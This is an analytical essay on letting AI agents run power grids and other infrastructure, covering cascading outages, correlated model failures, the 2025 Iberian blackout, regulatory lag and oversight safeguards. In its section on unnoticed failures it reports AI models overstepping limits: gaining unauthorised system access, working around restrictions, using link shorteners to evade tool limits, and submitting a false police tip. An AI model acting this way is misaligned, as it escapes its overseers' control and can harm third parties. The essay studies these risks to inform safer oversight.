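Then a tree touches one line, and a relay disconnects it. The other two lines now carry 600 MW each, 120% of their rating. If nobody reduces the flow in time, one of them trips too, and the last line has to carry the full 1,200 MW. It also trips, and the city loses all three lines although only one had a fault.

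| Lines in service | Flow per line at 1,000 MW | Flow per line at 1,200 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 MW (67% of rating) | 400 MW (80%) |
| 2 | 500 MW (100%) | 600 MW (120%) |
| 1 | 1,000 MW (200%) | 1,200 MW (240%) |

Together, the three lines should carry no more than two could carry if one failed, which is 2 × 500 = 1,000 MW. More generally, *n* equal lines with rating *R* can safely carry (*n* − 1) × *R* if the grid has to survive the loss of any one of them. If a line failed at 1,000 MW, control-room staff would have to cut the transfer to 500 MW before the grid could survive losing another.

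Suppose an agent decides how much power to bring in. The city needs 1,800 MW. The distant stations can supply up to 1,200 MW at €30 per megawatt-hour, and local stations can supply the rest at €50. Engineers tell the agent to minimise cost and keep each line at or below 500 MW. Those limits would allow a transfer of 1,500 MW, so the agent takes all 1,200 MW of the cheaper power and buys 600 MW locally. This saves €4,000 an hour (200 MW × €20 per megawatt-hour) compared with the safe transfer of 1,000 MW.

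The agent followed its instructions exactly. The engineers limited the flow on each line under present conditions, but not the flow it would carry after another line failed. The agent's record would also be misleading, because it would show a saving every hour until the first line tripped. A regulator who checked only whether any line had exceeded its rating would find nothing wrong.

In real grids, power rarely divides evenly, and many lines can exceed their continuous rating for a short time. Grid operators' conventional software also checks what would happen if each line failed, and an agent that had to pass that check would stop at 1,000 MW. The danger is greatest when an agent sets up its own study and omits the check. GridMind, the Argonne prototype, uses separate agents for the cost calculation and the outage check, so an engineer who asks only for the cheapest solution may get one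 that no agent has checked for line failures.

Microsoft's outage followed a similar course. According to Information Age, nearly 14% of the servers in one part of its network were already out of service when traffic from Teams moved onto the rest, just as US demand peaked. A hidden bug made servers freeze under that load. As designed, Microsoft's traffic software sent users to servers that still worked, and those froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. If traffic had stayed constant, each working server would have received over five times its normal share.

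Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the bug. The three lines in the example have no bug, only too little spare capacity. But in both cases the readings looked acceptable beforehand, and the automatic response to the first failures spread them. When engineers restarted Microsoft's servers, the servers froze again as soon as traffic returned, so undoing the original change may not end a cascade.

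### When many operators share one model

A faulty model can fail in many places that have no physical connection, because their operators bought the same product, whereas a power line can pass its load only to lines connected to it.

Suppose ten operators each run an agent that has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same hour is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is about once in ten thousand trillion years. If all ten agents use the same faulty model, and the same conditions trigger the fault everywhere, the chance is 1%, or about once every four days. The chance could be lower than 1% because the operators have different data, instructions and tools, so the fault may not affect all of them at once.

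The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, at 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 an hour, or 876 a year, but they cluster differently. Independent failures would be spread over about 838 hours of the year, nearly always one at a time, and neighbouring operators could usually help. The shared fault would cause failures in only about 88 hours, but all ten operators would fail in each of those hours and none could help the others.

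Shared failures are hard to see in ordinary statistics because each operator would report the same 1% failure rate whether the agents failed independently or together. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know when each failure happened and which model the agent was using. Even if only a tenth of the failures came from a common fault, all ten agents would fail together about once every 1,000 hours, or every six weeks.

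Buying from different providers reduces the risk less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how often both would be wrong, some wrong answers match by luck, and answering test questions is different from running a grid. Still, the result is a good reason not to estimate the chance of a joint failure by multiplying the models' individual failure probabilities, which assumes that models from different providers fail independently.

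Backup arrangements can also link systems that look independent. Microsoft had two separate gateway systems with different designs. When Teams had problems, its traffic moved to the gateway that also served email, and the extra load helped make that gateway fail. People can be a shared resource too. If a tenth of Waymo's taxis had asked for advice at once in February, each remote assistant would have had more than four cars waiting.

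A shared AI provider can cause trouble even if its model makes no mistakes. Lee asks operators to consider what they would do if an AI supplier failed and its product disappeared overnight. If ten operators depended on that supplier, they would all need to fall back to manual or conventional automatic mode at the same time.

### Can agents cope with an unfamiliar crisis?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue more generally that AI works well in ordinary conditions but fails in a real crisis. They reason that AI systems learn from past data, so they can handle the kinds of variation in that data. But crises often involve events with little precedent, and sometimes nobody understands the causes until afterwards. In such a crisis, a system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response, fall back on a routine that no longer fits, or behave erratically. Because other sectors depend on electricity and communications,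 the error can then spread far from where it began.

This argument is conceptual, and Sharma and Pursiainen did not test any agents. It is most convincing for narrow predictive models. A program that learned to forecast demand from data on ten ordinary winters has no good basis for predicting demand on a day when half the city has evacuated.

The claim that AI cannot deal with anything new is less convincing for agents built on current language models. Such an agent can run a power-flow solver on a network that never appeared in its training, because the physics is the same everywhere. Even the agent that Rojas and colleagues built on an old model repaired some simulated faults by trying a remedy and checking the result. Reid and colleagues report that agents' abilities have risen rapidly since late 2024, especially in software. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that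 AI has found so many security flaws that technology staff are scrambling to fix them. Finding a flaw that people have missed takes more than repeating familiar patterns, so the strong form of the claim is no longer tenable.

But in all of these successes, the agent could check its work. Reid and colleagues explain that software suits agents because errors show up quickly and a program can verify the output. Agents do worse on tasks that can't be checked quickly, and in long plans, where early errors compound.

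An agent may lose this check during a crisis on a power grid. A solver gives the right answer only if its model of the network is accurate, and during a blackout sensors may lose power and nobody may be sure which breakers are open. The agent in the repair experiment had an accurate simulator and could keep trying, but a real grid might not survive a second attempt. Novelty alone is therefore probably a poor guide to when an agent will fail. Whether the agent can still test an action before taking it matters more.

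People struggle in these conditions too. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and cause more misjudgements. They also accept full automation for stopping electrical cascades that move faster than people can react, provided engineers have built in safeguards. So the useful comparison is between an agent and the control-room staff who would otherwise be in charge, both working from the same bad data.

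Researchers could make that comparison in a simulator by giving agents and experienced staff the same blackouts, with some readings missing and others false, and counting how many customers each kept connected. They would also need to record the worst results, since an agent that usually beats the staff could still be more dangerous if its rare failures black out a whole region.

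## How quickly do failures unfold, and how quickly do regulators act?

A power grid can collapse in less than half a minute. Control-room staff take minutes to act, and AI providers take days or weeks to change a model or the software around it. Investigators usually need months to work out why the grid collapsed, and lawmakers need years to change the rules. Regulators cannot close this gap by working faster, so they have to decide beforehand what will happen in the seconds when they cannot act.

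### Twenty-four seconds in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. None of the causes investigators identified involved AI. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a cascade of rising voltage, which had never caused a blackout on the European grid before.

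Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Too much of it pushes the voltage up. Many power stations absorb some, and so do shunt reactors, large coils that staff connect to lower the voltage. If a power station that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. Protective equipment may then disconnect another power station to prevent damage, which raises the voltage again.

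| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage in Spain begins to vary significantly |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

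RTE explains in an account of its own grid that protective relays act in milliseconds, so a timeline in whole seconds is too coarse to show a single relay operating. But the timeline does show how quickly the relays, each protecting its own equipment, together blacked out two countries.

Control-room staff in Spain did not have time to lower the voltage by connecting more shunt reactors. At 12:32, only about 58% of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Staff had disconnected some reactors earlier that day, when swings in the grid pulled the voltage down, and had not reconnected them all. They had been dealing with unsettled voltage for two hours, but the last stage of the failure took 24 seconds. Staff connect reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E found that this takes longer than the cascade allowed.

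The automatic defences were fast enough but suited a different kind of failure. Both countries have load shedding, which cuts off customers when frequency falls so that demand matches supply. It activated but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines, which raises the voltage further.

### How fast frequency falls

Load shedding has to be automatic because frequency can fall within seconds. Conventional generators all turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe. When a large power station drops out, customers keep drawing the same power for a moment, and the difference comes from the motion of the machines that are still spinning. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. The initial rate of fall is

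*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *E*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency in hertz, Δ*P* is the lost power (the sudden gap between generation and demand) in gigawatts (GW), and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines in gigawatt-seconds. One gigawatt-second is the energy a 1 GW power station produces in a second. The 2 is there because the energy of a spinning mass is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

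Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 100 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its rotating machines and loses 2 GW of generation. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 100) = 0.5 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would take two seconds to reach 49 Hz, the level at which load shedding starts in continental Europe.

With half the stored energy, the same loss would bring the grid to 49 Hz in one second. Solar panels have no spinning mass, so a grid that relies heavily on them may have less time unless batteries or other equipment compensate. In practice, other power stations and batteries automatically raise their output within seconds, so the formula describes only the start of the fall in frequency.

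The three large losses in Spain totaled 2,010 MW, almost the same as in the example. But they were spread over 20 seconds, and Spain was still connected to the rest of Europe, whose machines store far more energy. This probably explains why the frequency held up until 12:33:19.

GridMind took 33 seconds to handle one request, longer than the whole Spanish cascade lasted. An agent that slow can't stop a collapse already under way or drive one second by second. It is more likely to do harm beforehand, by leaving the grid in a state where one ordinary fault is enough to start a collapse, as in the example of the three overloaded lines.

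### From weeks to years

ENTSO-E set up an expert panel two weeks after the blackout. The panel published the facts on October 3, 2025, and its final report on March 20, 2026, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The final report came 326 days after the blackout, which took 24 seconds to unfold.

The panel spent some of this time on analysis that nobody could have rushed, since it had 49 members and found many interacting causes. It also spent time waiting for data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that companies in Portugal and France supplied their data on time. In Spain, the panel had serious trouble getting good data from several network and generating companies, and some was still missing when it wrote the factual report. The final report leaves liability to the national authorities, so any penalties would take longer still.

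AI providers change their products much faster than this. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described new software that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

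A month is quick for a repair, but updates at that pace can make an investigation's findings out of date. If a provider updated its agent monthly, an investigation as long as ENTSO-E's would end about ten versions later. The findings might still be correct about the version that failed, but the regulator might learn little from them about the version in use.

Rule-making is the slowest. The EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Lawmakers have since delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, which is more than six and a half years after the proposal. They wrote the Act before AI agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is a poor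 fit for agents. Some of the delay is useful, because companies need time to prepare and a hurried law can be worse than a late one. But the delay also means that providers may have replaced a particular kind of agent by the time a rule about it takes effect.

| Time scale | What happens | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A relay disconnects equipment | Substation protection on RTE's grid |
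| Seconds | Frequency falls and a grid collapses | Spain and Portugal, 24 seconds from the first large loss to separation |
| Minutes | Control-room staff switch equipment | Spain's shunt reactors, which staff could not all connect in time |
| Days or weeks | A provider changes a model or its safeguards | Anthropic's new blocking software, about a month |
| Months | Investigators establish the causes | ENTSO-E's expert panel, nearly 11 months |
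| Years | Lawmakers write rules and bring them into force | The EU's AI Act, over six years to the first high-risk duties |

### When nobody notices

Investigators can start work on a blackout at once because everyone notices it, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour the company had found in its own records. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools.

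On July 18, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police an invented sighting through a web page that asked for information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had the model making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had been instructed not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), but the instructions did not rule out submitting a form. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

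Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the tip, which the police system marked as spam and no detective saw. But the police's arrangements did more to limit the impact than Anthropic's did, and an agent's mistake on a power grid might not be contained in the same way. If an agent wrongly changed the setting of a protective relay, nothing would look different until the next fault on that line, which could be months away.

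Anthropic could also have avoided the delay, because it already had the record of what Claude did. Before the summer, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test records, after the tests were over. In a separate case, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 records had missed the set containing this incident. The company then searched 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Thorough searches are therefore possible at that scale, but people have to trust an AI model to do most of the reading.

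Anthropic shut down the test the same day it found the Philadelphia tip. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Operators and regulators would probably save much more time by finding mistakes sooner than by responding to them faster.

### What "real time" can mean for a regulator

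When a failure cascades within seconds, the only regulation fast enough to affect it is a limit already built into the equipment or software. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) call this problem a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can judge or authorise the action. They want operators to define in advance what an agent may do, what it must never touch, how long it may act and what happens if its sensors fail. For example, an agent that defends a grid against intruders might be allowed to isolate part of a computer network but not to change relay settings.

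Yazdinejad and colleagues also propose thresholds for confidence, risk and effects on neighbouring systems. An agent that crosses one would have to either ask a person for approval or reduce its own authority. A 24-second cascade is too fast for a person to be asked, so agents in fast systems should lose authority automatically and regain it only when a person approves.

The Iberian blackout shows how much a failure depends on decisions made long before it. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many generators' protection settings did not match the requirements or the needs of the grid. Spanish rules expected conventional power stations to provide the required voltage support at least 75% of the time, but those that fell short faced no financial consequence. Regulators and grid companies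 could have corrected any of these problems in advance, but by 12:32:57 on the day of the blackout it was too late.

Real-time oversight can also mean that regulators receive live information. For an agent, this would include its current permissions, its model version, each action it takes and whether the operator has switched to the fallback. A regulator with this data could not have stopped the Spanish cascade, but in a failure involving an agent, it could learn within minutes which systems were involved and whether the same agent was behaving oddly elsewhere. Investigators would also have the data from the start, without having to get it from reluctant companies. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue, from a legal perspective, that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents or intervene in what they do.

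Live data is useful only if somebody looks at it. For example, the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from the night Claude sent it. A single feed covering many operators would also be valuable to intruders. A live feed is probably worth the cost and risk for agents that can act alone on important equipment, but not for software that only forecasts demand.

Finally, a regulator can give orders within hours, which is too late to stop a cascade but often early enough to affect what follows. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the time to restore power at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. An order issued two hours after the collapse would have come before most of that work was done. If an agent were the suspected cause, the regulator could tell the operator to keep it switched off during the restoration, tell other operators using the same model to limit its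 permissions, and tell the provider to preserve the version that failed. This is possible only if someone reports the failure promptly and the regulator has emergency powers. A hasty order can also do damage, for example by forcing ten operators into manual mode on the same night when few of them have enough staff.

### Is any of this new?

Infrastructure has run at these speeds for decades without AI agents. Conventional equipment carried out the entire Iberian cascade, and Yazdinejad and colleagues themselves describe fully agentic cyber defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. An engineer might go further and argue that agents change nothing, because nobody approves each action of a relay and regulators have coped by setting standards in advance.

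Agents change what a regulator can check beforehand. An inspector can work out when a relay will trip by reading its settings, but testing an agent gives only partial evidence of what it will do in the next case. A relay also keeps its settings until an engineer changes them, while a provider's update can change an agent's behavior at every operator that uses it.

Agents are likely to bring more change to work that takes minutes, such as redispatch or reconnecting a reactor. People have done most of this work so far, and regulators rely on that when they require training, set staffing levels or ask engineers afterwards why they waited. If agents take over, the hard limits around them will matter more, because fewer people will be able to catch a bad decision before the relays respond.

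Regulators' oversight of older automation is also incomplete. Protection settings are about the easiest things on a grid to inspect, yet many in Spain were wrong. Correcting them would be a sensible start, since the same settings would have to limit the damage from an AI agent's mistakes.

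## How much should an agent be allowed to do without a person?

An agent can reasonably act alone when the task is too fast for people, or when its mistakes would be small and easy to undo. For other work on critical infrastructure, the usual recommendation is that a person approve each action. Approval gives limited protection because someone with hundreds of proposals to check in a shift can't examine them all properly, so much of the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do.

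### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to divide the work between AI and people. A fully automated system acts without routine human involvement, within safety limits that engineers set beforehand. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person watches and can interrupt it or take over. With a human in the loop, the system can't carry out high-impact actions until a person approves them. A human in command sets the goals and limits and decides when the system must hand a decision to people, but does not handle individual actions.

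The table applies each mode to a task on a grid and one in transport.

| Mode | Grid task | Transport task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | A battery controller corrects a sudden fall in frequency | A driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian |
| Human on the loop | An agent adjusts voltage through the day while control-room staff watch | An agent retimes trains after small delays while a dispatcher watches |
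| Human in the loop | An agent plans how to reconnect a district after a blackout, and staff approve each switching step | An agent proposes closing a railway line for urgent repairs, and a controller decides |
| Human in command | Officials decide which districts get power back first | A city decides whether driverless taxis may run during a flood |

The practical difference between "on" and "in" the loop is that if the person does nothing, the action goes ahead in the first case but not in the second. Neither default is always safe. If an agent proposes to relieve an overloaded line while the engineer is on the phone, waiting for approval could mean losing the line. If it proposes to open a breaker for maintenance, a crew would lose an afternoon waiting.

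Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to run several modes at once and switch between them. Both accept more autonomy only where people can still monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight but does not prohibit full automation.

For driverless vehicles, they recommend a human on the loop in routine driving and human approval or command in emergencies. Waymo's arrangement doesn't match this. Its remote assistants can only advise, so its taxis are closer to fully automated even though people are on duty. When a company tells a regulator that it has human oversight, the regulator needs to find out what the people overseeing the system can see and stop.

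Switching modes is also risky. An agent is most likely to hand over when conditions are unusual, so staff get the hardest cases and the least time to understand them. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, a handover at the first large loss of generation would have given staff 24 seconds to respond, although the voltage had already been unsettled for two hours. An operator that switches to closer supervision at the first sign of unusual conditions, or when a storm is forecast, gives its staff a much better chance of responding in time.

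### Can people review what an agent proposes?

Suppose a grid agent makes 600 proposals in an eight-hour shift and each takes an engineer two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 20 hours, and one engineer has time for only 240 during the shift. To get through all 600 alone, the engineer would have to decide one every 48 seconds without a break.

Three engineers have 24 hours between them, which should be enough in total, but some proposals would have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and variable checking times), the average wait before an engineer looked at a proposal would be nearly three minutes. A fourth engineer would cut that to under half a minute. In a storm, the agent might make twice as many proposals, or 150 an hour. Three engineers can check only 90 an hour, so the backlog would grow by 60 an hour,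 and they would be approving plans for a grid that had since changed.

Staff under that pressure will probably check less carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping as the volume rises, and calls approving every action in an agent's long task "impossible by construction". That goes too far, since a maintenance agent that makes ten proposals a day can easily wait for approval of each. If staff watch the agent without approving its actions, their attention fades, and they need some way to tell a bad action from one that is only unusual.

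Even with enough time, people may trust the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Control-room software could easily create the same problem, for example by letting staff approve an action with one click but asking for a written reason when they refuse.

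Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence or none. Control-room staff are experts with a great deal at stake, so the results for online workers probably overstate their bias. But a study of experts who have time to think is weak evidence of how they would judge the 500th proposal of a shift.

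Evidence from control rooms is very thin. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) ran a pilot with one participant to test a neural network that recommends what to do if a piece of grid equipment fails. They used sensible measures: how long the work took, how many changes the participant made to the grid, how far equipment remained outside its limits, and heart-rate variability as a sign of mental effort.

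An operator could test how well its staff catch an agent's errors by mixing deliberately faulty proposals into simulator training and counting how many they approve. Suppose the agent makes 600 proposals per shift, 1% of them are wrong, and staff catch 80% of the errors. About one of the six faulty proposals would still get through each shift. Human approval would cut errors by a factor of 5, but even the lowest safety integrity level for protective equipment requires a factor of 10. To reach that level, staff would have to catch 90% of the errors on every shift.

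### Do people lose the skill to take over?

CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The most direct evidence comes from medicine and is mixed.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). They looked only at examinations done without the AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Lost skill could explain the fall, but so could a change in the patients or the season, because the researchers only compared two periods.

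*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

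The Norwegian trial is better designed, since it followed the same doctors through planned phases, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Both groups of doctors kept doing the examinations themselves, with AI pointing things out. If an agent took over redispatch completely, control-room staff would stop practising it, and they might lose more skill than either group of doctors could have.

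### Limits that need no reviewer

Some safeguards work even when nobody is paying attention. Suppose an operator lets an agent relieve overloaded lines by changing the output of one large battery.

The first safeguard is to give the agent narrow permissions. For example, the operator might let it change the output by at most 20 MW at a time and at most three times an hour. The agent can then shift no more than 60 MW in an hour, however badly it reasons. The operator needs both limits, because an agent with only the 20 MW limit could send a hundred commands in a row. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that an agent should never be able to change its own permissions, and that credentials for powerful actions should be issued only when needed and then expire.

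The next safeguard is to send data only out of the OT network, as CISA and its partners prefer. If the network sends the AI copies of its measurements this way, an intruder who takes over the agent gets the data but no route to the equipment.

Full separation works well for an agent that only recommends. An agent that acts alone needs a way to send commands back, which rules out full separation, but the operator can make that return path very narrow. A small gateway could accept a number between −20 and +20 for one named battery and discard everything else. Someone who manipulated the agent might still get it to send the wrong number, but could not get it to open a breaker.

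Before the command reaches the battery, a conventional power-flow program should check it. The program takes current measurements, applies the proposed change, and calculates the flow on every line, both as things stand and after the loss of each line in turn. If any line would exceed its limit, the program blocks the command. The details decide whether this works:

- The agent must not be able to skip the check, edit it or supply the network data for it.
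- The program has to block the command when its data is old or it finds no solution. GridMind's routine scored a faulty result and let it through.
- It has to count changes that it has approved but that haven't yet taken effect. Suppose a group of lines can safely carry 1,000 MW and now carries 900. Two agents each propose to add 80. Each proposal passes on its own, at 980 MW, but together they bring the flow to 1,060.

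Protective relays back up the other safeguards, but they remain independent of the agent only if it has no way to reach their settings. Relays can also spread a cascading failure, so an operator should treat them as the last defence and keep the other safeguards just as strict.

The last safeguard is a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners want operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch to it. An order to switch off an agent is of little use unless the fallback works, and it may not work if staff try to do exactly what the agent did, because people who can check only 240 proposals in a shift can't take over 600 adjustments.

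When the agent is off, staff need a simpler way to run the grid, with wider margins and fewer adjustments. In the earlier example of three power lines, they might bring in 800 MW of cheap distant power instead of 1,000 and buy the other 200 locally. If local power costs €20 more per megawatt-hour, this adds €4,000 an hour, or €96,000 a day. An economic regulator could approve the extra cost in advance so that it doesn't deter anyone from switching the agent off.

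The best way to test the fallback is to switch the agent off for a whole shift on an ordinary day and let staff run the system. This also gives staff practice.

### The case for keeping agents to low-risk tasks

The allied cyber agencies have set out the most cautious position, in two documents. In December 2025, CISA and its eight partners said that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its five partners advised organisations to use agents in IT environments only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Neither document rules out AI in a control room. CISA and its partners accept predictive models and AI recommendations to staff, but they ask operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

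The agencies' case is strong because nobody can yet show that an LLM-based agent fails rarely enough. If an agent passes *n* realistic tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 1,000, the agent would need to pass roughly 3,000 tests in a row. At that rate, an agent that takes 600 actions a shift could still take a wrong one about every other shift. Engineers might also have to start the tests again after a provider's update.

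Published research is far from this. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) reports that the largest networks in earlier studies had roughly 100 to 200 nodes, although GridMind's tests reached 300. A large transmission operator's network has about 10,000. The researchers designed a bigger experiment of 480 simulations, with models from two vendors, six prompts, four network sizes up to 100,000 nodes and ten attempts at each combination. That is a serious effort for this field, but a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would more likely than not be absent from all 480 simulations.

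Operators may also lose little by waiting where a conventional tool already does the job, and CISA and its partners tell them to check for one first. Their counterparts in the 2026 guidance say their limits apply only until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean physical safety, which can be read narrowly or broadly. Redispatch rarely endangers anyone directly, so a narrow reading would allow an LLM to do it. But a mistake in redispatch could black out a city, including people who depend on medical equipment at home, so a broad reading would rule out LLMs for almost every task on a grid. A regulator that copied the agencies' wording into a rule would have to list the tasks the rule covers.

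### Setting autonomy one function at a time

Others would decide separately for each function. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish how much an agent does without people from what it can see and affect, much as IMDA separates autonomy from permissions. They argue that the more an agent does alone, the less it should be able to affect, because people have fewer chances to correct it. An agent that only reads data can run without approval, but one that can make changes that are hard to undo should wait for a person.

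Their examples come from public administration, and they haven't tested the scheme on infrastructure. But their point that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, applies directly to a grid. A wrong switching command is just as hard to reverse when an engineer has approved it.

Safin and Balta also describe two kinds of pause. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, while an escalation happens when the agent judges that it needs help. Escalation saves staff time, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't escalate. ASD's ACSC and its partners insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Escalation is compatible with this rule if fixed checkpoints are the minimum and the agent can only add to them.

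This approach makes human approval more realistic. Suppose 570 of the 600 proposals are small battery adjustments that pass the power-flow check and can be reversed in minutes, and the other 30 involve switching lines. If only those 30 need approval, checking them at two minutes each takes one hour, compared with 20 hours for all 600. An engineer who spent the whole shift on them could give each one 16 minutes.

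Air traffic control offers a possible way to test each function. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the regulator-certified, simulator-based curriculum that trainee controllers take, and expert human instructors help judge the results. Because the curriculum is already certified, the regulator doesn't have to invent a standard. But examiners assume that a person who handles one situation well will handle a similar one sensibly, and an agent might fail on a variation that no trainee would find hard. Agents should probably be tested on many more variations than people are.

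A task can also look harmless only because it is assessed on its own. In the chain of agents described earlier, the trouble began with a demand forecast. Anyone who classifies functions by risk therefore has to trace each output through all its later uses.

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also recommend giving agents more autonomy in stages as evidence accumulates. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence is enough and whether some functions should ever qualify.

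### The cost of refusing AI

Adopters answer that keeping AI out also makes infrastructure less reliable. Picault and Goubet describe grids that are growing more complex and experts who have too little time to train newcomers. An agent could explore more possible solutions than engineers can by hand. It might prevent a blackout by finding a dangerous combination of outages that nobody had thought to study.

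The argument is more urgent in cybersecurity. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and the security community. The group argues that attackers already use AI to target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up, and it wants US policy to support AI defences in operational technology. The roundtables provide opinions rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a defence that waits ten minutes for approval may be useless against an attack that takes seconds.

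Companies also have motives other than reliability. Lee, whose company sells industrial cybersecurity, reports that some early adopters are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms, and that pressure from boards and investors is leaving less time for testing.

Operators can also get much of the benefit of AI without letting it act alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission control room. It offers staff several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the decision entirely to them. Adopters therefore have a stronger case for using AI than for letting it act alone, except where people are too slow to help.

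### Resilience first

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) note that AI is already spreading into infrastructure. They want operators and governments to apply established resilience practices now, before it becomes too costly to reverse course. They expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. As a warning, they point to utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

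On this view, an operator should ask how often the agent makes mistakes and also whether the service would continue if the agent failed or disappeared. An operator can withdraw an agent's permission in a minute, but it may need years to replace an experienced engineer. A regulator might therefore have more reason to review the staffing cuts that a permission makes possible than the permission itself.

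Pendleton and colleagues also point out that the infrastructure that relies on AI also supplies the power, water and telecommunications that AI needs. An agent in a distant data centre could be unreachable during a blackout it was meant to help end, so staff need to be able to restore the grid without it.

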